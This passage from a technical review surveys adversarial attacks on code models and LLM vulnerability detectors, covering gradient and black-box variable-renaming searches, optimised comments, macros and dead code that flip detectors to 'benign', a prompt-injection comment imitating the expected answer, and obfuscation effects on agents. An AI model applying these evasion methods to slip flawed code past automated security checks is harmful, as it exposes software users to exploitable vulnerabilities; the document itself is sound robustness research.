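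v′ = v + η∇ᵥL,

where ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss for each entry and η is the step size. The name with the largest entry in *v′* becomes the next candidate.

If the vocabulary contains only `buf`, `packet`, `data` and `tmp`, and the current name is `buf`, then *v* is (1, 0, 0, 0). If the gradient is (0, 0.2, −0.1, 1.4) and the step size is 1, *v′* is (1, 0.2, −0.1, 1.4), and DAMP tries `tmp`. The gradient only estimates the effect of a new name, so DAMP runs the model on the renamed program to check whether the answer has changed. If it hasn't, DAMP calculates a new gradient and tries again. It can also add an unused variable and choose its name in the same way.

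Yefet and colleagues tested DAMP on code2vec, a model that predicts a Java method's name from its contents. Renaming one variable with DAMP changed 94% of the predictions that had been correct, while random names changed 65.9% with the same number of attempts. When the edit added an unused variable instead, DAMP changed 78.2% and random names 45.1%. They suggest that renaming works better because the new name appears wherever the variable does.

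DAMP was much less successful against two graph neural networks whose task was to pick the correct variable for a gap in the code. It changed 42% of correct answers for one and 16% for the other, compared with about 4% for random changes to the characters in a name. This doesn't prove that graph networks are inherently more robust, because they chose from only two to five variables, while code2vec chose from about 200,000 method names and so had far more possible wrong answers.

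In the same year, *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), a search that needs no gradients. MHM proposes a random new name for a local variable, runs the model, and uses the label and confidence score to decide whether to keep the name. It is based on Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which usually keeps a change that helps but sometimes keeps one that doesn't, so that the search can escape dead ends.

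MHM takes its names from a fixed collection, whether or not they suit the code. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, give an example in which MHM replaced `buffer` with the name of an unrelated command handler. Their own black-box method, ALERT, tries to choose names a programmer might use:

1. It hides a variable's name and has a pretrained code model suggest replacements that fit the context.
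2. It keeps the 30 suggestions closest in meaning to the original name.
3. It ranks the program's variables by how much the target model's confidence falls when each name is hidden.
4. Starting with the most important variable, it chooses the replacement that lowers confidence the most, then moves on to the next variable.
5. If this fails, it runs a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters sets of renamings and keeps the most effective ones.

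Yang and colleagues attacked CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two pretrained models that they had adapted to three tasks. To make the comparison fair, they gave MHM the same natural names to choose from. ALERT had the higher success rate every time:

| Task | CodeBERT: MHM | CodeBERT: ALERT | GraphCodeBERT: MHM | GraphCodeBERT: ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 35.7% | 53.6% | 55.2% | 77.0% |
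| Clone detection | 20.1% | 27.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| Authorship attribution | 19.3% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 61.5% |

Both models were only about 64% accurate on the vulnerability task, which used Devign's dataset. Risse and colleagues' classifier, which only counted words, reached 63% on the same data, so it is not surprising that changing words changed so many of the models' answers.

Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Models of Code via Code Difference Reduction*, added structural edits. Their method, CODA, first finds the model's second most likely label for the target program. It then looks in the training data for similar programs with that label and edits the target to resemble them. For instance, if the similar programs mostly use `while` loops, CODA tends to convert `for` loops into `while` loops. It then renames the target's variables using names from those programs,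 starting with the names closest in meaning to the originals.

CODA's average success rate over five tasks was 73.0% against CodeBERT and 73.6% against GraphCodeBERT, compared with 38.5% and 46.7% for ALERT. CODA also ran the target model over 75% fewer times than ALERT. But it needs the training data, or something close to it, as well as the model's outputs, so the attacker has more access than the term "black-box" implies.

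One of CODA's structural edits can also change a program's behaviour. It splits an `if`/`else if` chain with conditions A and B into two separate `if` statements, and the second tests "not A, and B". If the code under the first `if` makes A false while B is true, both parts will run instead of one. Some of CODA's successes might therefore involve programs whose behaviour had changed, but the paper doesn't report how many.

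Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, compared ways to search for adversarial variable names under the same conditions, using three pretrained models and four tasks. On average, random search succeeded 26.2% of the time, MHM 38.0% and a genetic algorithm 49.3%. A simple greedy search, which always takes the best immediate step, reached 45.1% with about a sixth of the genetic algorithm's queries. A model can therefore look much more robust when tested with a weak search than with a strong one.

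### A large test on language models

Sun and colleagues (2026) applied a white-box search to much larger models. They combined 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions from three existing datasets, after removing duplicates. In their scenario, an automated security check blocks any code that a language model flags, with no human reviewer. The attacker wants to get flagged code through the check without removing the flaw.

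The researchers tested five edits: renaming a variable, adding a comment, adding an unused macro (a named text substitution that C processes before compiling), adding a block that the compiler skips, and adding a branch that never runs. Each edit contained a short string chosen by an optimiser, which used gradients to suggest changes, tested them and kept the best. The optimiser worked on ten functions at once to find a single string that would push the detector towards answering "benign" for all of them. The researchers then used the same string on every function the detector had flagged.

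They optimised one set of strings on a surrogate, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, and used it against all six detectors. For three detectors with available parameters, they also optimised strings on the detector itself. An attack counted as successful only if the detector gave a properly formatted answer of "benign", so refusals and garbled answers counted as failed attacks.

| Detector | Vulnerable functions flagged | Benign functions flagged | Complete resistance, transferred strings | Complete resistance, strings optimised on the detector |
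|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 16.8% | 0.32% | 0.13% |
| CodeAstra 7B | 69.1% | 70.0% | 5.00% | 0.12% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 99.0% | Not reported | 12.28% | 9.61% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 22.4% | 11.0% | 0.62% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 13.00% | No access |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 55.96% | No access |

In the most extreme result, CodeAstra flagged 3,454 of the 5,000 vulnerable functions, but only four of those detections survived all five edits when the researchers optimised the strings on CodeAstra itself. Text with no effect on a program can therefore almost completely determine the verdict. However, CodeAstra flagged benign code just as often, so its original detections were not evidence that it could tell vulnerable code from benign code.

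The success rates for individual transferred edits vary widely between models:

| Detector | Renaming | Comment | Skipped block | Unused macro | Dead branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% | 64.5% | 99.0% | 96.3% | 59.8% |
| CodeAstra 7B | 4.7% | 78.6% | 42.6% | 75.5% | 72.1% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 86.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 26.9% | 91.5% | 98.8% | 85.8% | 63.2% |
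| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 65.5% | 71.6% | 42.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.6% | 18.3% | 28.1% | 21.6% | 17.6% |

StarCoder2's results show how averages can mislead. Its average over the five edits is 19%, but an attacker who can use macros could remove 87.7% of its detections. A study that left out macros would have found the model very stable.

Even these figures depend on where the edits go, because complete resistance is measured with each edit in only one fixed position. When Sun and colleagues moved the comment elsewhere in the code, its success rate against CodeAstra ranged from 45% to 85%. Function length made little difference.

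Optimised comments succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 13.2% for comments of the same length made of random tokens. A developer's ordinary comment is therefore much less likely to mislead the classifier than one found by an attacker's search. For renaming, the gap was much smaller when the names were transferred from the surrogate. Random names succeeded in 7% to 30% of cases, depending on the model, and transferred names in 1% to 35%.

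Optimising directly on the detector made renaming far more effective. Its success rate against CodeAstra rose from 4.7% to 85.4%. Against Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the researchers compared several sources for the new name:

| Model used to optimise the name | Success rate against Qwen2.5-Coder 32B |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B itself | 92.6% |

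However, direct optimisation sometimes did worse than transfer. Transferred comments succeeded against Llama 64.5% of the time, compared with 42.0% for directly optimised ones. For skipped blocks against CodeAstra, the rates were 42.6% and 16.6%. The direct search therefore missed more effective edits, and Sun and colleagues suspect that it got stuck. In a separate test on the surrogate, the loss fell steadily when they optimised a name but soon stopped falling when they optimised a comment. Evaluators with white-box access should therefore test transferred edits too.

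These comparisons also limit what one can conclude about GPT-5-mini, whose complete resistance of 55.96% is by far the highest. Nobody outside OpenAI can optimise edits directly on it, so the figure covers only edits transferred from other models. Sun and colleagues tried names optimised on the larger Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, but these raised the success rate of renaming only from 10.6% to 13.4%, which is some evidence that GPT-5-mini is less sensitive. However, the 26.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B also looked moderate until direct optimisation raised it to 92.6%. GPT-5-mini also flagged more than half of the benign functions.

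Random variation probably explains little of the GPT-4o result. Its union rate was 87.0% at temperature 0 and averaged 85.2% over three runs at the more random setting of 0.7. GPT-5-mini ran at its default temperature because its interface doesn't let users change it. Its rates for individual edits were between 11% and 28%, low enough that noise could account for a noticeable part of them.

The choice of strings also adds uncertainty. When the researchers repeated the direct renaming attack with three different sets of ten functions, its success rate against Llama averaged 31.1%, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points. Most of the other figures come from a single set, so small differences between models or edits may not be meaningful. The gap between 0.12% and 55.96% is too large for the choice of strings to explain.

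Sun and colleagues separately tested an attack that adds a comment imitating the answer the model should give. It succeeded 55% to 99% of the time without any optimisation. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in its input as an instruction or an answer. It is a serious weakness in a detector, but its success rate doesn't measure how well the model understands code.

### Do unnatural edits count?

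A common objection to adversarial searches is that they find code no sensible programmer would write. Yang and colleagues cite a study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects in which reviewers rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names or breaches of coding conventions. An attacker gains little by fooling the model if a reviewer would reject the edited program. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their optimised strings often look unnatural and that an automated style checker might flag them. Their success rates do not account for such a check.

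*Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for the objection. GPT-4 rated the naturalness of successful adversarial examples from 1 to 5. Examples from MHM averaged 1.16, and even those from ALERT, which is supposed to choose natural names, averaged 1.94. Mu and colleagues conclude that more than 80% of the examples from leading renaming attacks are detectable.

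People have rated ALERT's examples as much more natural than GPT-4 did. Participants in Yang and colleagues' own study gave them an average of 3.95 out of 5, against roughly 2 for the original MHM. Four programmers in Tian and colleagues' study rated ALERT and CODA at about 4.5. The tests were not equivalent, and the ratings evidently depend on who judges the code and how closely they examine it. Yang and colleagues used only short functions, of up to 200 tokens, while GPT-4 was told to check how well every name fit the program.

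Requiring plausible names also doesn't prevent attacks. Wen and colleagues ran the same searches with random strings as names and with names suggested by a code model. The genetic algorithm's average success rate was 53.2% with random strings and 49.3% with suggested names. In clone detection, suggested names had the higher success rate, at 16.8% compared with 5.6% for random strings.

How much it matters that an edit looks unnatural depends on how the classifier is used. In an automated check like the one Sun and colleagues describe, no person reads the code before the model's output takes effect, so a strange name doesn't hinder the attacker unless another tool rejects it. Where people review every change, the success rates for strange-looking edits overstate the danger. Those rates would be even more misleading as estimates of everyday errors. The 13.2% from random comments is a closer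 guide to those errors than the 91.5% from optimised ones, although ordinary comments aren't random tokens either.

An unnatural edit can still reveal what a model relies on. If a comment changes the model's prediction, the model is using comments as evidence, and ordinary comments may affect it too. Wen and colleagues defend adversarial edits as stress tests because everyday edits can make a model fail in the same way. Edits based on what developers do can even do more damage than synthetic ones. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on AI agents, developer-based edits cut the average success rate at finding vulnerabilities from 32.8% to 19.1%, while standard synthetic edits cut it to 26.9%.

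## How often do such edits change the answers of models that read source code?

Edits not optimised against a model do much less damage than the strings Sun and colleagues searched for. Their effects are also less consistent: the same edit can make one model miss a flaw and help another detect it.

In an early test in 2020, Rabin and Alipour made seven kinds of edit to Java methods and had two neural networks guess each method's name. The networks often changed their answers after an edit, sometimes even when the edit barely changed the text. Both networks are now obsolete, but later researchers have studied the same question with larger models and security tasks.

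### Fine-tuned models that identify authors

Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, fine-tuned seven pretrained code models to identify a program's author, which means they trained the models further on labelled examples of that task. The models were right about 96% of the time on five of the six datasets. Average accuracy was 67% on the sixth, which contains short solutions to puzzles from the programming site LeetCode.

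To attack the models, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite LeetCode solutions in 28 ways. They submitted each edited solution to the site to confirm that it still solved the problem, and used a parser to check that GPT-4o had made the requested edit. The attacks succeeded 42.18% of the time against PbNN, an older network that reads paths through the syntax tree, and less often against six of the seven newer models. The exception was Code Llama, the largest model, but the researchers had only enough memory to train 0.24% of its parameters.

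The most successful edits were deleting comments, removing unused code, adding print or logging statements, restructuring functions and changing the control flow. Dipongkor and colleagues attribute this to the number of tokens these edits change. That is plausible, but deleting comments also removes evidence of who wrote the code, so some of the resulting errors are reasonable. Adding print statements also changes a program's output, though not the value that a LeetCode solution returns.

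The models also relied on different kinds of token. The researchers measured this with Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributed to an answer. PbNN depended heavily on comments and preprocessor lines, UniXcoder on identifiers, and Code Llama on keywords. The four smallest models used many kinds of token and lost less accuracy, presumably because any one edit left most of the tokens they relied on unchanged. Two of the four had also undergone contrastive pretraining, a separate defence that may also have reduced their losses.

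### A fine-tuned detector and six prompted models

In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared UniXcoder, which they had fine-tuned on BigVul, with six language models that they prompted without extra training for the task. They tested all seven on C and C++ functions from BigVul, starting with 100 vulnerable and 100 benign functions in each language. They prompted the language models to describe the code, pick out risky parts, analyse those parts and then give a verdict.

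The researchers used six fixed edits, with no search for the most damaging version:

| Edit | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|
| Give variables security-related names | Little |
| Give a function a name that suggests a vulnerability | Lower accuracy across the models |
| Give a function a name that suggests safety | Lower accuracy across the models |
| Add a risky library function but use it safely | Shifted some models towards "vulnerable" and others towards "benign" |
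| Add a safety check that doesn't fix the flaw | Lower accuracy across the models |
| Hide an unsafe call behind a safe-looking macro | Little |

Not all of these edits preserve behaviour. Some add code that runs, and the macro can replace a safe call with an unsafe one. They fit Risse and Böhme's looser definition, which only requires the vulnerability label to stay the same. The false safety check was tested on only 22 C functions and 6 C++ functions. The paper's description of the two function renamings doesn't match its sample counts, so it is unclear which names the vulnerable functions were given.

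Wu and colleagues report the average relative change in accuracy, which is not an attack success rate:

| Model | Type | Mean relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted | −4.4% |
| UniXcoder | Fine-tuned | −6.1% |
| o3 | Prompted, reasoning | −13.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | Prompted, reasoning | −14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Prompted | −14.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Prompted | −18.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted, reasoning | −19.1% |

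Large changes can cancel out in these averages. Suppose a model correctly labels 20 of 100 benign functions before an edit and 30 afterwards. That is a relative rise of 50%, which would offset a halving of its accuracy on vulnerable functions. A similar effect helped GPT-4o. Over the first four edits, its accuracy fell by 6.3% on C but rose by 6.7% on C++, which Wu and colleagues attribute largely to its low starting accuracy on one group of functions. Its first place is therefore weak evidence that its answers were stable.

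Accuracy on unedited code did not predict the robustness ranking. Gemini had the highest score of the six language models before the edits and lost the most accuracy, while UniXcoder had the highest score of all seven models and ranked second for robustness. Seven models are too few to prove that accuracy and robustness are unrelated, especially since the six language models had nearly the same F1 scores, from 0.61 to 0.66. Still, the result shows that a benchmark score can't replace a robustness test.

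UniXcoder's F1 score was about 0.85. Unlike the other models, it had trained on functions from the same dataset, so the comparison doesn't show that small fine-tuned models are better detectors in general. Risse and colleagues' word-counting classifier did about as well on a different sample of BigVul, so it is unclear how much of UniXcoder's advantage came from analysing what the code does.

### Obfuscation in four languages

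Li and colleagues tested a much wider range of edits. They grouped their 19 obfuscation techniques into 12 test conditions and applied each to 565 vulnerable files in C, C++, Python and Solidity, a language for programs that run on a blockchain. They then gave the original and edited files to 15 language models from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI families.

Each answer received a score from 1 to 4:

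1. The model reported no vulnerability.
2. It reported one or more vulnerabilities, but not the right one.
3. It reported only the right one.
4. It reported the right one along with others.

Scores of 3 and 4 counted as successes. This is stricter than a yes-or-no verdict because the model has to name the right type of flaw. But every file was vulnerable, so a model could list many possible flaws without being penalised for false alarms. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 15 models tested, scored the answers, and the researchers checked its scores on 100 cases.

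They counted a loss when an edit turned a success into a failure, and a gain when it did the reverse. They report both as shares of all cases, including those where the model had missed the flaw from the start. Dividing the losses by the average success rate before the edits gives an approximate attack success rate, shown in the last column:

| Language | Files | Flaw identified before edits | Losses, of all cases | Gains, of all cases | Losses, of initial successes |
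|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 128 | 58% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 18% |
| C++ | 84 | 19% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 48% |
| C | 143 | 15% | 8.4% | 7.1% | 58% |
| Python | 210 | 17% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 44% |

The last column shows that once the models had identified a flaw, they were about three times as likely to miss it after an edit in C as in Solidity. This reverses one of the paper's conclusions, since Li and colleagues call Solidity the most sensitive language and C and C++ comparatively stable. The models had far more correct answers in Solidity to begin with, so more of them could change.

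Virtualisation did the most damage, with an attack success rate of about 80% on the C and C++ files. Mixing in a second programming language came next, at about 75%. Layout changes usually did less. The results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, show how much the effect depends on the files as well as the edit:

| Edit | Solidity | C++ | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 24% | 29% |
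| Meaningless names | 75% | 18% | 24% |
| Comments deleted | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Formatting changed | 79% | 23% | 27% |
| Equivalent loops and conditions | 77% | 17% | 20% |
| Inline assembly | 74% | 10% | 28% |
| Calls to another language | 80% | 7% | 16% |
| Constants re-encoded | 77% | 17% | 23% |
| Data restructured | 77% | 18% | 28% |
| Data accessed at run time | 74% | 20% | 29% |
| Opaque predicates | 76% | 17% | 26% |
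| Control flow flattened | 81% | 24% | 30% |
| Virtualisation | 74% | 5% | 5% |

The figures are the share of files in which the model identified the right flaw. Virtualisation reduced this share to almost zero for C and C++ but hardly changed it for Solidity. The Solidity files averaged 35 lines and contained nine types of flaw, compared with 256 lines and 119 types for C. A model that lists several of the nine types has a good chance of including the right one.

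The edited files may also contain errors. GPT-4o produced all of the roughly 6,800 files, and Li and colleagues say they checked each one by hand and corrected any errors, but it is very hard to confirm by eye that a virtualised 256-line program still contains the same flaw. They also found that losses were more common when obfuscation made the code simpler, which they think is because such edits remove useful context. But code can also become simpler because GPT-4o has left something out, in which case failing to find the flaw might be correct.

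Li and colleagues gave a smaller set of 40 files to two coding agents, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5 and Codex running GPT-5-Codex. The agents usually found more flaws than the 15 models, with or without obfuscation, but inline assembly and virtualisation still caused losses. The researchers call the agents "substantially more robust" but elsewhere say their rates of loss and gain are "almost identical" to those of ordinary models. The test can't settle which is right, because the researchers chose the files on which the 15 models' answers had changed most, which exaggerates those models' instability. Each result for one language and one edit also rests on only five files.

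### Are small models and reasoning models more fragile?

Li and colleagues report that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters are much more likely to lose correct answers, and that extra size above that boundary helps only slightly. Their design can't establish such a boundary, because only two of the 15 models fall below it and both are 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. The next two, at 8 billion, are versions of Llama, so the model family changes along with the size. The paper's own summary of the finding also contradicts it, describing the larger models as less stable.

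The success rates give no reason to treat 8 billion parameters as a safe minimum either. Qwen2.5-7B identified 13% of the C++ flaws before the edits and averaged 13% after them. DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly a hundred times larger, fell from 24% to an average of 16%. These are only net changes, so answers that changed in opposite directions cancel out.

The second claim concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Li and colleagues say these models do better on ordinary code but, in the Qwen and Llama families, lose more correct answers under obfuscation. The study's design suits this claim better, because it pairs each of five ordinary Qwen and Llama models with a reasoning counterpart of the same size. Across the four languages, that makes 20 comparisons on unedited code. The reasoning model identified more flaws in seven and fewer in ten, so the first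 half of the claim doesn't hold for these pairs.

The second half might be true, but the evidence is weak. The researchers counted losses as a share of all cases, not just the cases the models initially got right. The reasoning models were also trained on another model's outputs (distillation), which may have changed more than their ability to reason.

It is still unclear whether reasoning makes a model more sensitive to such edits. Wu and colleagues had their six language models translate Java programs into Python after behaviour-preserving edits. The three reasoning models' success rates fell by 12% to 13%, compared with 6% to 8% for the other three. In the vulnerability test, however, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Scout, run without reasoning, lost more accuracy than o3 and Qwen3 did with it.

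Newer models have since replaced every prompted model in these tests, including GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and DeepSeek-V3 and R1. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models, which often work as agents that can search and run code. The results for small fine-tuned models such as UniXcoder are more relevant today, because models of that size are still a practical choice where computing power is limited.

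### Working with protected code

Software companies often obfuscate their code to protect it from copying. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can still work with such code. They had seven models translate short programs from C++, Go, Java and JavaScript into Python, then ran tests to check whether the translations worked. This measures how well a model can follow what obfuscated code does, although it is not a classification task.

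| Model | Correct translations, original code | Correct translations, obfuscated code |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1% | 48.9% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 90.0% |

The two strongest models were barely affected. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, did much better on obfuscated code than Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which has the same number of parameters but lost 12 points.

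The paper also breaks down the Java results by type of edit. On average, the seven models translated 54.1% of the original programs correctly. Dead code raised this to 59.9%, simple renaming to 58.2%, and random names and the removal of comments and whitespace each raised it to 56.6%. Only CodeCipher, which learns changes meant to confuse language models, lowered the average, to 53.7%. These gains are hard to attribute to better understanding, because dead code adds no useful information about a program.

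The test was also easier than finding a vulnerability. Its programs came from HumanEval, a widely used set of short programming problems that come with written descriptions of what each function should do. The models received that description when it was available, and four of the five types of obfuscation aren't designed to remove it. A model can also translate a function line by line without judging whether it is safe. If the original lacks a length check, a faithful translation would lack one too.

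### What the harmful edits reveal

An edit is most informative about a model when it leaves the flaw as easy to find as before. Renaming does this because every operation and every missing check stays visible, so a model that changes its answer must have been using the name as evidence. Virtualisation makes the flaw harder to find, and a model that fails on virtualised code may be unable to do the extra decoding.

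By this test, Wu and colleagues' function renamings are more revealing than virtualisation, even though they lowered accuracy less. Misleading function names and safety checks that didn't work lowered accuracy across the models, while alarming variable names had little effect. The models seem to use a function's name, or the presence of a check, as a summary of what the code does. This is a sensible shortcut in ordinary code, since a function called `check_length` usually does check a length. It fails when the name is wrong or the check doesn't cover the dangerous operation.

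Accurate names can also help a model follow an algorithm. In their study of protected code, Wen and colleagues describe a binary search whose variables `low`, `high` and `mid` were renamed `a`, `b` and `c`, with the operations unchanged. GPT-4.1 got the loop condition wrong when translating the renamed version, but translated the program correctly once the original names were restored.

Removing a misleading name could therefore improve an answer. Suppose `sum_header` called a helper named `copy_checked` that didn't check the length. A model that relied on the name might classify the code as safe. If the name were meaningless, the model would have to use the helper's body, where the missing check is visible. Li and colleagues explain their gains similarly, suggesting that obfuscation can remove misleading cues and focus a model on the code that matters.

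The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and at least some of the gains may have simpler causes. One possible cause is random variation, since they compared only one answer on each original file with one on each edited copy. The same types of flaw, such as out-of-bounds writes and use of freed memory, were near the top of the lists for both losses and gains, which is consistent with random variation.

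Models also treat obfuscation as a sign of flaws, so they report more flaws of every kind. When the names in the Python files were made meaningless, Qwen2.5-14B identified the right flaw in 21% of the files, up from 14%, but it also reported some flaw in 77%, up from 49%. With or without the original names, a little over a quarter of the files it flagged had the right diagnosis, so its diagnoses had become more frequent but no more accurate. DeepSeek-V3 likewise reported a flaw in 70% of the original C++ files and in all of the virtualised ones. Both changes would look like improvements if the scoring only checked whether the model reported a flaw.

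## Do agents that can search and run code avoid the problem?

A one-pass classifier must answer from the code it is given, but an agent can look for more evidence. It reads files across a repository, forms hypotheses about where a flaw might be, and checks them with tools. For example, an agent could open the misleadingly named helper `copy_checked` and find no length check. It could also compile the program with a sanitizer and run it on a 20-byte input. The exit code and crash report would then show whether the input triggers the flaw, as *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) explains, regardless of the names in the code.

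Feedback from running code can help agents a lot. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find inputs that would make C and C++ programs take a particular branch. Seven models succeeded in 19.3% of tasks on average without feedback, and in 36.4% when a tool reported how close each attempt had come. The programs were unedited, so the experiment doesn't show whether feedback protects agents against misleading code.

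Running a program is also better at confirming a flaw than at ruling one out, because a crash proves that the flaw exists, while a normal exit may only mean that the agent tried the wrong input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, analysed 300 runs of one agent and found that checking a hypothesis took 11.1 times as long as forming it. The agent formed 32 hypotheses in an average run, started to check 24 and abandoned 63% of those checks. A misleading cue can therefore do harm just by changing what the agent checks first.

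### Edits copied from ordinary development

In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested agents on tasks from *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. CyberGym usually gives the agent a description of the flaw, but Zhu and colleagues withheld it. The agent had to write a proof of concept, an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched one.

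To find natural edits, the researchers had a language model describe the changes in 2,047 C and C++ commits (saved sets of changes to a project). They grouped the descriptions and kept the 21 most common kinds of edit. Eleven reorganise the code, for example by moving repeated statements into a helper function. Six add safeguards, such as checking a return value, and four are meant to improve performance. The model then applied each kind of edit to the test projects without being given the locations of the flaws. For comparison, the researchers used six standard synthetic edits: deleting comments, reformatting, renaming identifiers, turning `if` chains into `switch` statements, adding dead code, and turning loops into recursion.

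They tested seven models in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, for a total of nine combinations. The mean success rate was 32.8% on the original code, 26.9% after synthetic edits and 19.1% after natural ones. Natural edits lowered the average for every combination:

| Model and harness | Original code | Natural edits | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63% | 37% | 41.8% |
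| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53% | 32% | 39.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Code | 48% | 22% | 55.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Claude Code | 30% | 17% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 27% | 18% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 27% | 18% | 33.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol, DeepSeek Harness | 20% | 12% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 17% | 12% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10% | 6% | 38.0% |

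Stronger agents were not more stable. Claude Mythos 5.2 had the third-highest success rate on the original code but the largest relative drop on the edited code. The harness mattered at least as much as the edits, since GPT-6 Sol did slightly better on edited code in Codex than on original code in Claude Code.

These edits are natural, but many are large. The median number of changed lines ranged from 154 to 7,215, depending on the type of edit. Size doesn't explain the damage, because the most harmful type, a change in how the program manages memory, had a median of only 368 changed lines. Combining edits did more harm. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex averaged 34.4% with each of three edits alone, 26.7% with pairs of them and 20.0% with all three.

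### Bigger budgets, more reasoning and rewriting first

Zhu and colleagues tested whether extra effort would make up for the edits, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. For the budget and reasoning tests, they chose six of the natural edits that had harmed this agent most.

Each attempt normally had a budget of $2. Raising it to $8 made no difference on the original code, where success stayed at 63.3%. On the edited code, success rose from about 30% at $2 to 41.7% at $4 and then levelled off. The extra money therefore closed about a third of the gap. (The paper also gives the remaining gap as 19.8 points, which doesn't quite match these figures.)

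More reasoning helped mainly on the original code. The success rate on that code was 20.0% with no reasoning, 63.3% at the "high" setting and 58.3% at the maximum, where long reasoning probably used up too much of the $2 budget. On the edited code, the best result was 33.2%, at the maximum setting.

The researchers also applied four of the edits in reverse, for instance by copying a shared helper's code into the places that called it. These edits lowered success too, so the harm can't come simply from one style of code being harder to read than its opposite.

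Finally, they gave the agent $8 to rewrite the edited code so that it was easier to analyse before starting its usual search. When they told it which edit they had applied, rewriting recovered an average of 25.9 percentage points on synthetic edits but only 3.5 on natural ones. Success on naturally edited code was still 30.1 points below success on the original code. This is probably because synthetic edits leave visible traces. A model can tell that `v0` is a poor name and choose a better one, but nothing about an ordinary helper function shows that it was added.

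### About ten tasks, and no test runs

A major limitation of the October study as a test of agents is that its prompt told them not to build or run the project. They could write small Python scripts to produce an input, but they couldn't try that input on the program. The results therefore show how well agents search and read edited code, but not how much running the program would help.

Letting the agents test their inputs might have helped considerably. Zhu and colleagues examined 109 failed attempts on edited code from six tasks. In 80% of them, the agent stopped and submitted an input that didn't trigger the flaw, which a test run would have revealed. GLM-5.3 in Claude Code solved only 10% of the original tasks in this study. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same combination solves 84.5% under CyberGym's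 usual rules, which let agents test their inputs. The missing descriptions and tight budget presumably account for some of this difference.

The study is also small. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many tasks the main test used, but most of the success rates are multiples of 1/30, which suggests ten tasks with three runs each. They report a p-value of 0.004 for the drop, the lowest their test could produce with nine combinations. The test treats the agents as the sample, so it shows that the drop is consistent across agents on these tasks but provides little evidence about other tasks.

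The task selection could exaggerate the drop. The researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code within 20 minutes, and some of those successes might have been lucky. But when they ran the original tasks up to nine more times, the success rate stayed between 62% and 65%. The gap between the original code and the six harmful edits was also stable, at 33 to 35 points.

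Repeated runs can't remove a subtler selection bias. If small details make some versions of a program easier for a model, selecting versions it has solved will favour the easier ones. Almost any change would then make the task harder, which could also explain why reversed edits hurt performance. The models may also have seen the original public code during training, which might have a similar effect.

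To check whether their task selection had affected the results, Zhu and colleagues added eight tasks chosen at random from a wider pool. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 66.7% to 36.6%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 20.8% to 9.8%, and Claude Opus 5's from 8.3% to 2.6%. These relative drops were at least as large as those in the main test, so selection is unlikely to explain most of the effect. However, eight more tasks is a small addition, and the results don't rule out familiarity as an explanation.

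Tests and fuzzing can't prove that the edited programs were equivalent to the originals, but replaying each flaw's known trigger confirmed that the flaw was still present.

### Agents that could run the code

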